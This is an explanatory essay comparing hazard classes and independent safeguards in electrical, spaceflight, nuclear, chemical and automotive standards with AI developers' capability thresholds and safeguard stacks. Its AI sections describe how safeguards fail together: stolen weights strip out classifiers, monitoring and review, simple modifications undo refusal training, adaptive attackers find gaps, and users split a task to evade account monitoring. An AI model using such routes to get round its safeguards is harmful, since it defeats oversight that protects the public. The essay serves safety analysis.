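# Hazard classes and independent safeguards: product-safety rules compared with AI capability thresholds

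## Hazards, safeguards and what it means for them to be independent

Some product-safety standards sort hazards into classes by how much harm they can do, and set the minimum protection a manufacturer must provide for each class. IEC 62368-1, the international standard for electronic equipment, has three classes and requires two safeguards or a single reinforced one for the most dangerous. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published similar rules. A company tests its model and commits to stronger protection if the model can do something dangerous enough, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. In both fields, the upper tiers usually rely on several safeguards. How much protection this adds depends on whether the safeguards fail separately or together.

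A hazard is a potential source of harm. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), takes that definition from a guide for people who write safety standards, and lists electric shock, crushing and drowning among the kinds of hazard. Electropedia's *harm* (2013) defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A pan of boiling water is the same hazard at the edge of the stove as on the back burner with its handle turned in. Moving it to the back burner and turning the handle in lowers the risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The British product-safety regulator, OPSS (2021), ties the level of a hazard to the severity of the harm and the number of people it could reach. The level does not depend on precautions, so an engineer can classify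 a hazard before anyone has designed a safeguard.

A safeguard is any measure placed between a hazard and the people it could harm, such as the guard on a saw or the child-proof cap on a medicine bottle. Engineers and AI developers also use the terms barriers, layers, controls and mitigations to mean much the same thing. Safeguards that are meant to work together against the same harm form a stack. A child-proof cap and a high cupboard are a stack against poisoning, but a smoke alarm is not part of that stack because it protects against fire. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a typical AI stack as a model trained to behave safely, with filters on its inputs and outputs and monitors on the content.

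Safeguards wear out and break, so engineers also ask what would still protect people from the hazard in a single-fault condition, a state in which one component or safeguard has failed. A car whose footbrake has failed is in a single-fault condition, and the handbrake is there to stop it. This analysis considers one fault at a time, which is reasonable only if double faults are rare. They are rare only if the first failure does not make the second likely.

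### Independence and common-mode failure

Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Consider a front door with two locks. If the same key opens both, a thief with a copy gets through the second lock as easily as the first. If the locks need different keys but the owner keeps them on one ring, a thief who steals the ring can open both. Even if the owner keeps the keys apart, a hard enough kick splits the frame that holds both bolts. Each lock may be excellent, but both fail because of something they share, which can be outside the locks themselves, like the key ring or the door frame.

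Whether two safeguards are independent therefore depends on the danger they guard against, and a claim that they are independent is incomplete unless it specifies that danger. For example, two locks with separate keys are close to independent when the danger is a stolen key, but not at all independent when it is someone kicking the door in.

Drouin (2016) uses water pumps to distinguish three easily confused ideas in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) account for lay readers. Redundancy means having several pumps where one would do the job. Independence means giving each pump its own piping and compartment, so that one burst pipe or flooded room cannot stop them all. Diversity means driving some pumps with electric motors and others with steam, so that a power cut leaves the steam pumps running.

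Drouin uses independence to mean physical separation, such as separate pipes and rooms, which is narrower than the definition in terms of probability. Pumps in separate rooms can still all fail in the same week if they were made with the same defective seal. Separation and diversity are meant to keep the failure of one pump from making the failure of the next more likely, but a floor plan can't show whether they succeed.

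A common-mode failure occurs when one shared cause defeats several safeguards, as with the stolen key ring. Definitions of the term differ. The IEC uses "common cause failure" when several items that would otherwise be considered independent fail from a single cause, and adds that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014) requires both a single cause and the same manner of failing. IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures*, from a drilling-industry glossary, reserves the term for items that fail in the same way, perhaps from different causes. The shared cause is what matters when counting safeguards. If a flood shorts out one pump and washes away the fuel for another, the reactor loses both pumps even though they failed in different ways. The broad definition at the start of this paragraph covers that case.

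*On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports common-cause failures in virtually all complex systems that rely on redundancy, and counts them among the major contributors to the risk from nuclear plants. The causes are often ordinary, such as the vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance listed in the textbook chapter *Common cause failures*. They can also be extreme events. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, give the example of the tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. The plant's power supply had plenty of redundancy, but too much of it was exposed to the same flooding.

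### Defence in depth

Defence in depth is the practice of using several safeguards because no single one is reliable enough. Drouin traces the idea to the trench warfare of the First World War and its use in nuclear power to the 1950s. In a 1957 report, the US Atomic Energy Commission argued that even if a series of failures destroyed a reactor's core, the public would be safe unless "two additional lines of defense" also failed. According to the NRC's glossary entry *Defense in depth*, the aim is that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

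An engineer might prefer to spend the whole budget on one superb safeguard, but the words "no matter how robust" rule out relying on it alone. Drouin's reason is that knowledge is imperfect. Planners provide for every accident they can conceive of, but an accident they did not conceive of can still happen, or one they foresaw can take an unexpected course. A second safeguard provides protection if they were wrong about the first. In a reactor the safeguards follow one another. Flood-tight doors and earthquake-resistant buildings limit disruption, emergency pumps cool the core if disruption comes anyway, a leak-tight structure holds in any radioactivity, and emergency plans protect the neighbours if it escapes. Bengio and colleagues use the more familiar example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together cut infections substantially.

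A 1961 accident shows both the value of the practice and its weak point. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, and the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless. The last, a low-voltage switch, prevented the detonation. Ee and colleagues cite the accident as a warning against relying on one safeguard or even a handful. It is also an example of common-mode failure, because a single crash disabled three of the four mechanisms.

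Defence in depth is usually explained with the Swiss cheese model, made famous by the psychologist James Reason. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Holes placed at random will seldom line up across several slices, but if a single cause put the same hole in every slice, they always will. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this to AI. They use "failure mode" for a condition in which a safety technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, and point out that if every technique in a stack had the same failure modes, the stack would protect no better than one technique alone. If the failures were independent, a stack of mediocre techniques could be far safer than a single good one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI models to write,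 defend and test software, similarly describes independence as the resource that defence in depth uses up.

### The safeguards AI developers use

AI developers have explicitly adopted defence in depth because, as in other fields, any single safeguard can fail. Bengio and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and that preventing some harms may require several safeguards at once.

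Two of the main safeguards are applied to the model before anyone uses it. Developers can filter harmful material, such as certain virology papers, out of the training data so that the model never learns from it. Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and mistakes are hard to avoid in such large datasets. Developers can also use human ratings and practice attacks to train the model to refuse harmful requests. However, they need examples of an attack before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new attacks.

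Other safeguards apply once the model is in service. Classifiers are programs that scan what the user types and what the model writes, and block what looks dangerous. Account monitoring searches a user's activity for signs of malicious intent, so the developer can close the account. It has trouble detecting people who split a task into innocent-looking parts, for example by asking in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which of its wires must touch. Vetted access limits a model, or its riskier functions, to customers the developer has screened. Protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, keeps outsiders from stealing a copy. In human review, a person inspects what the system has flagged, or approves an action before the system takes it. People are too slow to do this for every message in a chat service with millions of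 users, and they tend to trust automated systems too much.

That makes seven safeguards, but they are not all independent. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's classifiers, account monitoring, access checks or human reviewers. One theft therefore removes four safeguards besides the one it broke. The effects of data filtering and refusal training remain in the copied model, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simple modifications to a model were enough to get around its safeguards. They also count controls on the sale of reagents needed for a biological attack as part of defence in depth, and those controls would still be in place after the theft.

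A stack of AI safeguards may also face an adaptive attacker, someone who studies the stack and searches for inputs that all its safeguards miss, whereas the vibration that wears down a pump is not directed at its weakest part. In November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time with ten attempts, although attacks of one common kind had become less successful over time. Models and safeguards have both changed since, so that figure may no longer hold.

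### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. The framework is a document that sets out how the company will test its models and respond to the results. Bengio and colleagues describe its central device as an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time.

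Each developer sets its own thresholds. In December 2025, the research organisation METR counted twelve companies with a published safety framework, nine of which used capability thresholds (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). A company usually starts from threat models, which are plausible routes by which a model could lead to catastrophe, and works back to the abilities each route would require. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

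Lawmakers have begun to ask AI developers for capability thresholds, but they let the developers set the levels. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice calls for measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The standard for power supplies, by contrast, sets the limits of each energy class for every manufacturer.

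The measurements are also less certain than a voltage reading. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically lack the numerical limits on risk found in aviation and nuclear power. A framework may therefore require more safeguards without limiting how often the safeguards as a whole may fail.

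When a rule requires two safeguards for a class of hazard, an inspector can confirm compliance by finding two. But the second adds protection only if it stops some of what gets past the first, and it adds as much as an independent safeguard would only if the first one's failure doesn't change the second's chance of failing. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work devoted to which AI safety techniques share failure modes. They tentatively concluded, from a theoretical analysis limited to ways of training and designing models, that the techniques have many failure modes in common, though with notable variation.

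## How the electrical equipment standard assigns safeguards to energy classes

IEC 62368-1 covers audio, video, computing and communication equipment, from phone chargers to office printers. It requires two safeguards, or a single reinforced one, for the most dangerous energy sources. This requirement comes from a more basic rule about what a person may touch after one part of the equipment has failed.

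The wording and figures quoted here come from the 2018 edition, as India adopted it in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 62368-1 : 2018* (2018). The fourth edition, IEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2023), keeps the same headings for the energy classes and the kinds of person but extends the clause on fixing wires to other conductive parts. Manufacturers today would take their exact limits from the fourth edition. BSI's explanatory report on that edition, *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2025), gives the reasoning behind many of the clauses.

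### The three-block model

In an electric shock, a burn or a crushed finger, energy passes from a source into part of a body. Engineers draw this as three blocks in a row: the energy source, the transfer and the body part. They put a safeguard in the middle block to make a harmful transfer less likely. A safeguard can weaken, slow, divert or contain the energy, block its path, or switch off the source. For example, a grille over a fan blocks fingers, and an earthed metal case diverts current. Gloves, warning labels and trained habits also count as safeguards.

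The model comes from hazard-based safety engineering, a method that starts from the ways a product could hurt someone and identifies the protection it needs. Ecma International, an industry standards body, used the method to write its standard ECMA-287. Its slides on that standard, *Safety of Electronic Equipment*, present the method as a flow chart. The engineer identifies an energy source and decides whether it is hazardous. If it is, the engineer works out how the energy could reach a body, designs a safeguard to prevent that, and tests it. If the safeguard fails the test, the engineer improves it or adds another, then tests again.

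Ecma developed ECMA-287 because multimedia products in the mid-1990s were making it harder to separate computers from home electronics, which had safety standards with different requirements. The older standards also tended to prescribe particular designs, so committees had to revise them whenever the technology changed. Ecma passed its draft to TC 108, the IEC committee responsible for IEC 62368-1. According to BSI, the committee did not intend the new approach to change the existing safety philosophy much. The three-block model therefore mostly gives a common explanation for protections that manufacturers already used.

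Ecma's flow chart classifies a source as either hazardous or not. IEC 62368-1 also has a middle class, for energy that causes pain but not injury, and one basic safeguard is enough for that class.

BSI's first choice for reducing risk is to limit every source to class 1, so that no safeguard is needed. Safeguards built into the equipment rank second, followed by those in the building, those that people wear, and finally those that depend on behaviour. The ranking follows an international guide for people who write safety standards, which warns that "even well-designed guards and protective devices can fail or be violated".

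### The three classes and their limits

A person may notice a class 1 energy source, but it does not cause pain. A class 2 source causes pain but not injury, and a class 3 source causes injury. Fire hazards have parallel classes with their own limits. Ignition is unlikely with class 1. It is possible with class 2, but the fire would stay small. It is likely with class 3, and the fire would grow and spread quickly.

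For electric shock, the classes have the labels ES1, ES2 and ES3. These are the limits for a steady supply, meaning one that lasts two seconds or more:

| Class | Direct current | Alternating current up to 1 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| ES1 | up to 60 V, or up to 2 mA | up to 30 V, or up to 0.5 mA |
| ES2 | up to 120 V, or up to 25 mA | up to 50 V, or up to 5 mA |
| ES3 | above 120 V and above 25 mA | above 50 V and above 5 mA |

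The alternating figures are root-mean-square values, the usual way of stating a mains voltage such as 230 V.

A source exceeds a class only when both its voltage and its current are above the limits, because a harmful shock takes enough voltage to drive current through the body and enough current to do damage. A car battery can deliver hundreds of amperes, but it is an ES1 source because it supplies only 12 V. A capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, can be at 30,000 V and still be ES1 if its capacitance is no more than 0.133 nanofarads, because it has so little charge to release. At 300 nanofarads or more, the voltage limit drops to 60 V. The current limits also depend on duration. A single pulse of up to 10 milliseconds can carry 200 mA and remain ES2, which is eight times the ES2 limit for a steady direct current.

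The limits are precise, but the drafters acknowledged that the threshold for pain or injury depends on body mass, age, health and skin, and can differ even between people who look alike. They based the limits for shock and burns on how the body responds, and those for moving parts, radiation and fire on experience and other safety standards.

The standard does not divide hazardous substances into classes, because its drafters found that the national and regional regulations governing them did not allow a practical classification. A designer still has to contain a harmful liquid, and may add a second container as a supplementary safeguard, but no class determines how many safeguards are needed.

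Engineers classify a source by its highest level in normal operation, in abnormal operation and after a single fault. Abnormal operation includes foreseeable misuse, such as covering the ventilation openings. Suppose a circuit runs at 12 V direct current but rises to 150 V, with ample current available, when one component short-circuits. It is a class 3 source even if that component never fails. A manufacturer may declare a source to be in a higher class than its measurements require, but not a lower one.

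### Who can reach the source

The protection a source needs also depends on who can reach it. A skilled person, such as a repair technician, has the education or experience to recognise hazards and deal with them. An instructed person has had training or supervision from a skilled person. Everyone else is an ordinary person, including people who never use the equipment but happen to be near it. Clause 4.3 sets the minimum for each combination:

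| Energy source | Ordinary person | Instructed person | Skilled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | No safeguard | No safeguard | No safeguard |
| Class 2 | At least one basic safeguard | The person's own precautions | The person's own skill |
| Class 3 | A basic and a supplementary safeguard in the equipment, or one reinforced safeguard | A basic and a supplementary safeguard in the equipment, or one reinforced safeguard | The person's own skill, with a safeguard on other class 3 sources nearby during servicing |

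For trained people, the drafters counted precautions and skill as safeguards that replace some of the hardware. They assumed that these safeguards work, except against reflexes. A technician startled while repairing one class 3 source may jerk back into another that is out of sight, so the second source needs its own safeguard. BSI adds that the space may be so cramped that the technician is likely to touch the second source by accident.

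Ordinary people sometimes have to remove a basic safeguard to service the equipment. If a class 2 source is behind it, they must be able to see a notice before they start. The notice must identify the source and explain how to stay safe and how to put the safeguard back.

All these requirements rest on the assumption that nobody will deliberately create a condition that could cause pain or injury. Designers must allow for a careless user who blocks a vent, but not for an adaptive attacker.

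### Why one reinforced safeguard can replace two

A basic safeguard provides protection under normal and abnormal operating conditions. A supplementary safeguard provides protection if the basic one fails. In a power cord, the plastic around each wire can be the basic safeguard and the outer sheath the supplementary one. Together they form a double safeguard.

The standard's introduction gives the principle behind the table. In normal and abnormal operation, nothing within an ordinary person's reach should be able to cause pain or injury. After a single fault, anything within reach may cause pain but should still be unable to cause injury.

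The number of safeguards follows from this principle. If a class 2 source has one basic safeguard and it fails, the user may get a painful shock. The principle allows that after a fault, so one safeguard is enough. With a class 3 source, the same failure could injure the user, so some protection must remain. A supplementary safeguard can provide this protection, as can a single safeguard that remains effective under single-fault conditions, which the standard calls a reinforced safeguard.

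This works partly because of how the Bureau of Indian Standards text defines a single fault. The fault can be the failure of any one component or safeguard, "but not a reinforced safeguard", so engineers do not have to analyze what would happen if reinforced insulation failed. A design that relies on reinforced insulation has no second safeguard, so safety depends heavily on the requirements insulation must meet to qualify as reinforced.

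Where air separates two conductors, the standard sets a minimum gap, or clearance. At a peak of 2,000 V and frequencies up to 30 kHz, basic and supplementary insulation each need 1.27 mm. Reinforced insulation needs 2.54 mm, as much as the other two combined. At very high voltages, the reinforced gap is less than twice the basic gap. At 100,000 V, for example, reinforced insulation needs 395 mm and basic insulation 230 mm.

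Solid insulation must meet thickness and strength requirements. At working voltages above the ES2 limits, basic insulation generally has no minimum thickness, but a single piece of reinforced insulation must be at least 0.4 mm thick. Designers can use thinner sheets if they use at least two. With two separable sheets, each must pass the voltage test for reinforced insulation by itself, and with three, any two must pass together, so the insulation could lose a sheet and still pass.

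A "single" reinforced safeguard can therefore contain redundancy. It need not have diversity, in the sense Drouin used for pumps with different power sources, because all the sheets may be made of the same material, and a weakness in that material would affect every sheet.

If the sheets do not separate, the laboratory tests them together, at twice the usual test voltage for two sheets or one and a half times for three or more. For reinforced insulation with three or more inseparable sheets, the laboratory also tests whether the inner sheets can resist hidden damage. It bends each of three samples around a rod under tension and then applies at least 5,000 V.

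Most of these are type tests, which a laboratory runs on a representative sample to judge the design. A pass is good evidence that the design can work, but the test cannot detect a brittle batch of plastic that arrives at the factory a year later. For certain semiconductor parts filled with insulating compound, one route to approval also includes a voltage test on every unit during manufacture, which can catch some defects that a type test would miss.

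### Safety interlocks

Insulation blocks a dangerous source without changing it, while a safety interlock automatically lowers the source's class before the higher energy can reach anyone. In a paper shredder, for example, an interlock can cut the power when someone lifts off the cutting head, so the blades stop before fingers reach them.

The interlock must act in time, because blades still spinning when fingers reach them can cause injury. Its protection also depends on every part involved in stopping the blades, including the switch, the wiring and the connections. The introduction to the standard lists interlocks among the possible basic, supplementary and reinforced safeguards against moving parts, so calling a device an interlock does not specify how much protection it provides. An interlock must meet separate requirements if it protects an ordinary person from a class 2 or class 3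 source, or an instructed person from a class 3 source.

The standard does not cover functional safety, which concerns whether control systems carry out their safety tasks correctly. BSI explains that the equipment in scope includes computers that can control safety systems, so functional safety rules would have had to cover computer processes and software. A different standard, IEC 61508-1, covers functional safety.

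### Where the standard assumes independence

A double safeguard protects after a fault only if its two halves do not fail together. The standard defines supplementary insulation as "independent insulation applied in addition to basic insulation", but the definition does not specify what makes insulation independent.

Clause 4.6 applies the assumption to the fixing of wires. A loose wire inside a product can bridge the gap that protects the user, so wires must be secure enough to prevent this. Engineers checking the design assume that "two independent fixings will not become loose or detached at the same time". One acceptable arrangement is a wire soldered to its terminal with a separate fixing close by. An inspector examines and measures the arrangement and, if in doubt, applies a force in the worst direction.

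The assumption is reasonable if the danger is one badly soldered joint, but weaker if both fixings face the same stress. An overheated terminal could melt the solder and soften a nearby plastic clip, and years of vibration could loosen both.

Other rules do more to keep safeguards from failing together. When basic and supplementary insulation form a double safeguard, engineers calculate the voltage each must withstand by assuming a short circuit across the other. Without this rule, the failure of one could expose the other to more voltage than it was designed to withstand.

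The physical tests also expose safeguards to shared causes of failure. When a laboratory drops a charger, the fall strains the case, the joints and the internal insulation at once. Afterwards, a user must still be unable to reach a class 3 source of electric shock, and the other safeguards must still work. Laboratories also heat moulded plastic safeguards to check that they do not warp enough to stop working. In effect, the drafters listed shared causes they could foresee and required products to withstand them. The tests give less assurance about causes not on the list, or about ageing that takes longer than a test.

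Sometimes one of the two safeguards depends partly on the building. A desktop computer with a metal case may rely on basic insulation inside and an earth connection through its plug. If the insulation fails, the current can flow to earth through the wiring instead of through the user. A fault inside the computer is unlikely to damage the building's earthing, so one fault is unlikely to defeat both safeguards. However, the manufacturer doesn't control the building's wiring, and the standard assumes that the earthing works. In a house where it has failed, every appliance that relies on it has only one safeguard left. Finland, Norway and Sweden require some equipment that depends on earthing to carry a marking that tells users to connect it to an earthed socket.

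### A worked example: a phone charger

One example is a phone charger that plugs directly into a 230 V socket and supplies 5 V direct current. The example covers only electric shock because the designer has to assess fire separately.

The designer first classifies the input as ES3, because the mains voltage is far above the ES2 limit of 50 V and the socket can deliver far more than 5 mA. The neutral wire is also ES3, even though its voltage is normally close to that of the earth. The output is well below 60 V, so it is ES1 however much current the phone draws, provided that it stays within the limits when something fails.

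Anyone might pick up a phone charger, so the designer has to protect ordinary people by putting a double or reinforced safeguard between the mains and the user. Current could reach the user through the case or along the charging cable, and the designer has to block both routes.

Suppose the designer chooses a single moulded wall as the case's reinforced insulation. The wall must be at least 0.4 mm thick and survive the tests for plug-in equipment. The laboratory presses on the case with a steady force, which BSI lists as 100 newtons, drops the charger, and heats the plastic to release any stresses left from moulding. The case passes if it still insulates and keeps the mains parts out of reach.

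The cable is harder to make safe, because energy has to pass through the charger to the phone. A transformer transfers the energy without a direct electrical connection. Current in a coil on the mains side creates a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in a second coil on the phone side. The standard requires double or reinforced insulation between the two sides, and the designer again chooses reinforced insulation.

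The designer then works out the clearance. A fault in the supply network can temporarily raise the mains voltage, and for a 230 V supply the standard sets this temporary overvoltage at a peak of 2,000 V. At frequencies up to 30 kHz, that requires a reinforced clearance of 2.54 mm. The designer must also calculate the clearance needed for brief surges, which the standard sets at 2,500 V for equipment of this kind, and use the larger result. Higher frequencies inside the charger may require a clearance wider than 2.54 mm.

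Engineers next simulate faults by short-circuiting or disconnecting components on the phone side one at a time, including the rectifier, which turns alternating current into direct current. The output must stay within the ES1 limits each time. If the designer had chosen double insulation for the transformer, the output would also have to stay within the ES2 limits after either half of the insulation failed. The user might then feel pain but would not be injured, as the principle for single faults requires.

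If the charger passes, the ES3 source stays inside it, so the bare metal at the end of the cable needs no further safeguard. The phone needs none against shock either, unless it generates a dangerous voltage of its own.

The connector is therefore in class 1 partly because of the reinforced insulation in the transformer. If that insulation broke down, mains voltage could reach the connector, with nothing between the connector and the user's hand. The single-fault analysis excludes this failure, so protection against it depends on the thickness, clearances and tests that qualified the insulation as reinforced.

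## How other industries tie the number of barriers to the severity of harm

IEC 62368-1 requires a second safeguard, or a reinforced one, wherever a single failure could injure an ordinary person. Several other industries also require more protection as the possible harm gets worse. Some fix the number of safeguards, while others limit how often the harm may happen and let engineers work out how many safeguards are needed. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes instead follow complete sets of precautions. The industries also differ in what an engineer must show before two safeguards count as independent.

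### Failure tolerance in spaceflight

The rule most like the energy classes comes from NASA's *SSP 51721*, which covers equipment flown to the International Space Station. NASA sorts hazards by their worst outcome. A marginal hazard might bruise an astronaut. A critical hazard could destroy a major part of the station, or cause an injury that needs a crewmate's help or a flight surgeon's advice. A catastrophic hazard could kill or disable someone, or destroy the whole station.

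Suppliers usually deal with marginal hazards through their own internal practices. A critical hazard needs two safeguards, so that no single failure or operator error can cause the harm. A catastrophic hazard needs three, so that no combination of two failures or operator errors can cause it. IEC 62368-1 considers only one fault at a time, even for an energy source that could kill.

Toxicologists assume that the whole quantity of a chemical escapes into the cabin, however unlikely that is. A liquid that could cause irritation lasting more than half an hour without treatment is a critical hazard. One that could do lasting damage to the eyes is catastrophic and needs three safeguards, such as three sealed containers, one inside another. The containers would not count as three safeguards if the liquid could eat through all of their seals.

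NASA counts safeguards, which it calls controls, as independent only when no single credible fault, incident or environment could defeat two of them. The supplier has to look for shared causes, and two requirements address common ones in advance. The equipment must normally stay safe if the station's power suddenly fails, and its safeguards must work in the worst heat, vibration and pressure they will meet. Applying the definition still depends on someone thinking of the shared cause and judging it credible.

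Safeguards against accidental activation are often inhibits, devices such as switches that each block a dangerous function. In a bulletin on explosive devices, NASA (2023) recommends enough inhibits that no two faults can set off a device and kill the crew. Three switches that all close on the same computer command would not be independent, because one wrong command would close them all. NASA applied the two-failure rule to the Space Shuttle's payloads before the station's current rulebook existed, and counted radio signals alongside failures and operator errors.

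Some parts, such as the wall of a pressure vessel, cannot have a spare. For these, NASA accepts "design for minimum risk", in which extra strength and strict checks replace one or two additional safeguards, much as reinforced insulation replaces a double safeguard. NASA also considers a part's record. Push-in pull pins, which are small removable fasteners, have failed so often that NASA does not count them as equivalent to a design that tolerates two failures.

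The supplier analyses the hazards, and a safety review panel approves the reports on critical and catastrophic hazards. NASA also recommends that people other than the designers develop the methods for checking the design.

NASA's (2023) standard for crewed spacecraft, approved in December 2023, has a lower fixed minimum. The system must tolerate at least one failure without catastrophe, and engineers decide through analysis whether it must tolerate more. It must also meet numerical criteria for the risk to the crew. NASA does not simply demand more safeguards, because they add mass and complexity, which can make the whole spacecraft less safe.

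The same standard states that "redundancy alone does not meet the intent of this requirement". Identical backups can all fail in conditions nobody anticipated. Backups of different designs can also fail together, for example if their power cables share a conduit that is cut.

### Double contingency in nuclear work

A nuclear chain reaction can start by accident if too much uranium or plutonium collects in one place, or if water surrounds it. The burst of radiation can kill people nearby. To prevent such criticality accidents, the American standard ANSI/ANS-8.1 recommends the double contingency principle. *Process Analysis* (2007), part of a US Department of Energy standard, tells analysts to document that "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions" must occur before an accident is possible.

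The principle does not grade severity because it deals with one kind of accident. It also counts changes in conditions, whereas NASA counts safeguards. According to DOE, the intent is to control two independent parameters, such as the mass of uranium in a container and the amount of water around it. Weighing the same batch on two scales controls only one parameter. If controlling a second parameter is impractical, analysts may rely on at least two controls on the same one, provided that the controls failing together is about as unlikely as two unlikely events coinciding.

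A change also counts only if it is unlikely enough. A flood in the room generally qualifies, but a worker's failure to sign off a checklist may not. A single cause can produce two changes. For example, a fire might set off the sprinklers and bring down a shelf, leaving containers piled together in water.

*Discussion Of Contingencies*, guidance for people who review these analyses, says that if the analyst cannot show that a change is unlikely and independent of the others, the reviewer must treat it as part of normal operation. The design must then be safe even when that change happens, and the analyst has to find two other changes that qualify. *Identify Potential Contingency Scenarios* tells analysts to consider common-mode failure when they choose controls. It also ranks passive features above active devices, and both above rules for workers. For example, a tank too narrow to sustain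 a chain reaction is a passive feature because its shape prevents the reaction even if workers forget the rules.

According to a paper in the NRC's document collection, the principle is a recommendation because some rare conditions cannot satisfy it. The paper adds that people who wrongly claim to have followed the principle face a higher risk while believing they have reduced it. However, the NRC requires designers to follow the principle for new facilities and processes under its Part 70 rules. It separately requires that accidents with severe consequences be "highly unlikely".

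In the presentation *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements*, NRC engineer Tripp asks whether double contingency is the same as "highly unlikely". Meeting one requirement may not satisfy the other. The number of contingencies alone cannot answer the question, because two events that each happen once in ten years are a much weaker defence than two that each happen once in a thousand years. An analyst also cannot prove that an accident is not credible just by listing four controls that would all have to fail.

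### Layer of protection analysis

Oil and chemical companies often start from a target frequency for the harm. Their usual method is layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the American chemical engineers' organisation CCPS, traces the method to arguments over how many safeguards a plant needed, where the loudest or most persistent person occasionally won.

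LOPA replaces the argument with a multiplication. The analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong, which is called the initiating event, and multiplies by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed:

Frequency of harm = frequency of initiating event × probability that safeguard 1 fails × probability that safeguard 2 fails × ...

The company compares the result with a limit it has chosen for harm of that kind. If the result exceeds the limit, it adds a safeguard or improves an existing one. Severity therefore affects the number of safeguards indirectly, through the limit. However, CCPS reports that some companies also fix how many independent safeguards a hazard needs.

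*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through an example in which ships deliver petrol to a storage tank 50 times a year. Operators open the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 deliveries, or 0.25 times a year. A high-level alarm that fails one time in ten reduces overflows to 0.025 a year. If the company's limit is one overflow in 100,000 years, the remaining safeguards may let through only one in 2,500 of the cases the alarm misses.

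Overflows can have other causes too, such as a stuck gauge or a miscalculation of the space left in the tank. Chambers adds up the frequencies from all the credible causes, typically three to five. If a company checks each cause separately, each can fall within the company's limit even when the total exceeds it.

The multiplication is correct only if the safeguards fail independently of one another and of the initiating event. The alarm in this example reads the same gauge that operators use to fill the tank. It can still warn them if they open the wrong valve, but it won't sound if the gauge sticks, so the analyst has to leave it out of the calculation for a stuck gauge.

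British regulators and industry set out the rules in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which they wrote after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. A safeguard has to be effective, independent and auditable:

- To be effective, it must detect the problem, determine what to do and act in time. A sensor that nobody responds to is only part of a safeguard.
- To be independent in the simplest form of the analysis, it cannot share a sensor, a valve or even an operator with another safeguard or with the initiating event.
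- To be auditable, it must allow people to check, through realistic tests where necessary, that it still works as well as the analysis assumes.

If an accident begins because an operator fails to stop filling a tank, an alarm that depends on the same operator to respond may not count as an independent safeguard. Primatech, a safety consultancy, lists seven attributes that CCPS proposed for these safeguards, including access security and the management of changes to the plant.

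Safeguards are often hard to separate completely. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes safeguards that are "almost" independent, with separate components but a shared supply of electricity, compressed air or cooling water. The British guidance allows a more detailed analysis in which independence need only be "sufficient". When the plant's ordinary control system both causes the problem and forms part of the safeguard, the analyst may credit that safeguard with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

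The company or its consultants normally do the analysis. After Buncefield, British regulators examined studies from fuel depots and found problems, including inconsistent treatment of links between initiating events and safeguards.

### ASIL decomposition in cars

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for electronic safety systems in road vehicles, engineers give each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how likely the dangerous situation is and how well the driver could control it. A higher level requires more rigorous design and testing, but engineers can use redundancy to relax the requirements on each part.

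Part 9 of the standard (ISO 2018, an edition since marked for revision) covers ASIL decomposition, in which engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones that must each achieve the safety goal alone. They can then develop the two parts to lower levels. The engineering notes *ASIL Decomposition* give the example of electric power steering, where a level D requirement becomes two level B requirements on separate channels.

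Decomposition is optional, so a manufacturer can build one part to level D, just as a charger maker can choose one reinforced safeguard instead of two ordinary ones.

*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if engineers cannot assign the two requirements to sufficiently independent parts, both keep the original level. The manufacturer must then develop both steering channels to level D and saves nothing by splitting the requirement. To support a claim of independence, engineers carry out a dependent failure analysis, looking for things that could disable both channels, such as a shared resource or a bug introduced by the same compiler (the program that turns source code into processor instructions). Using different programming languages or software suppliers can remove some of these shared causes.

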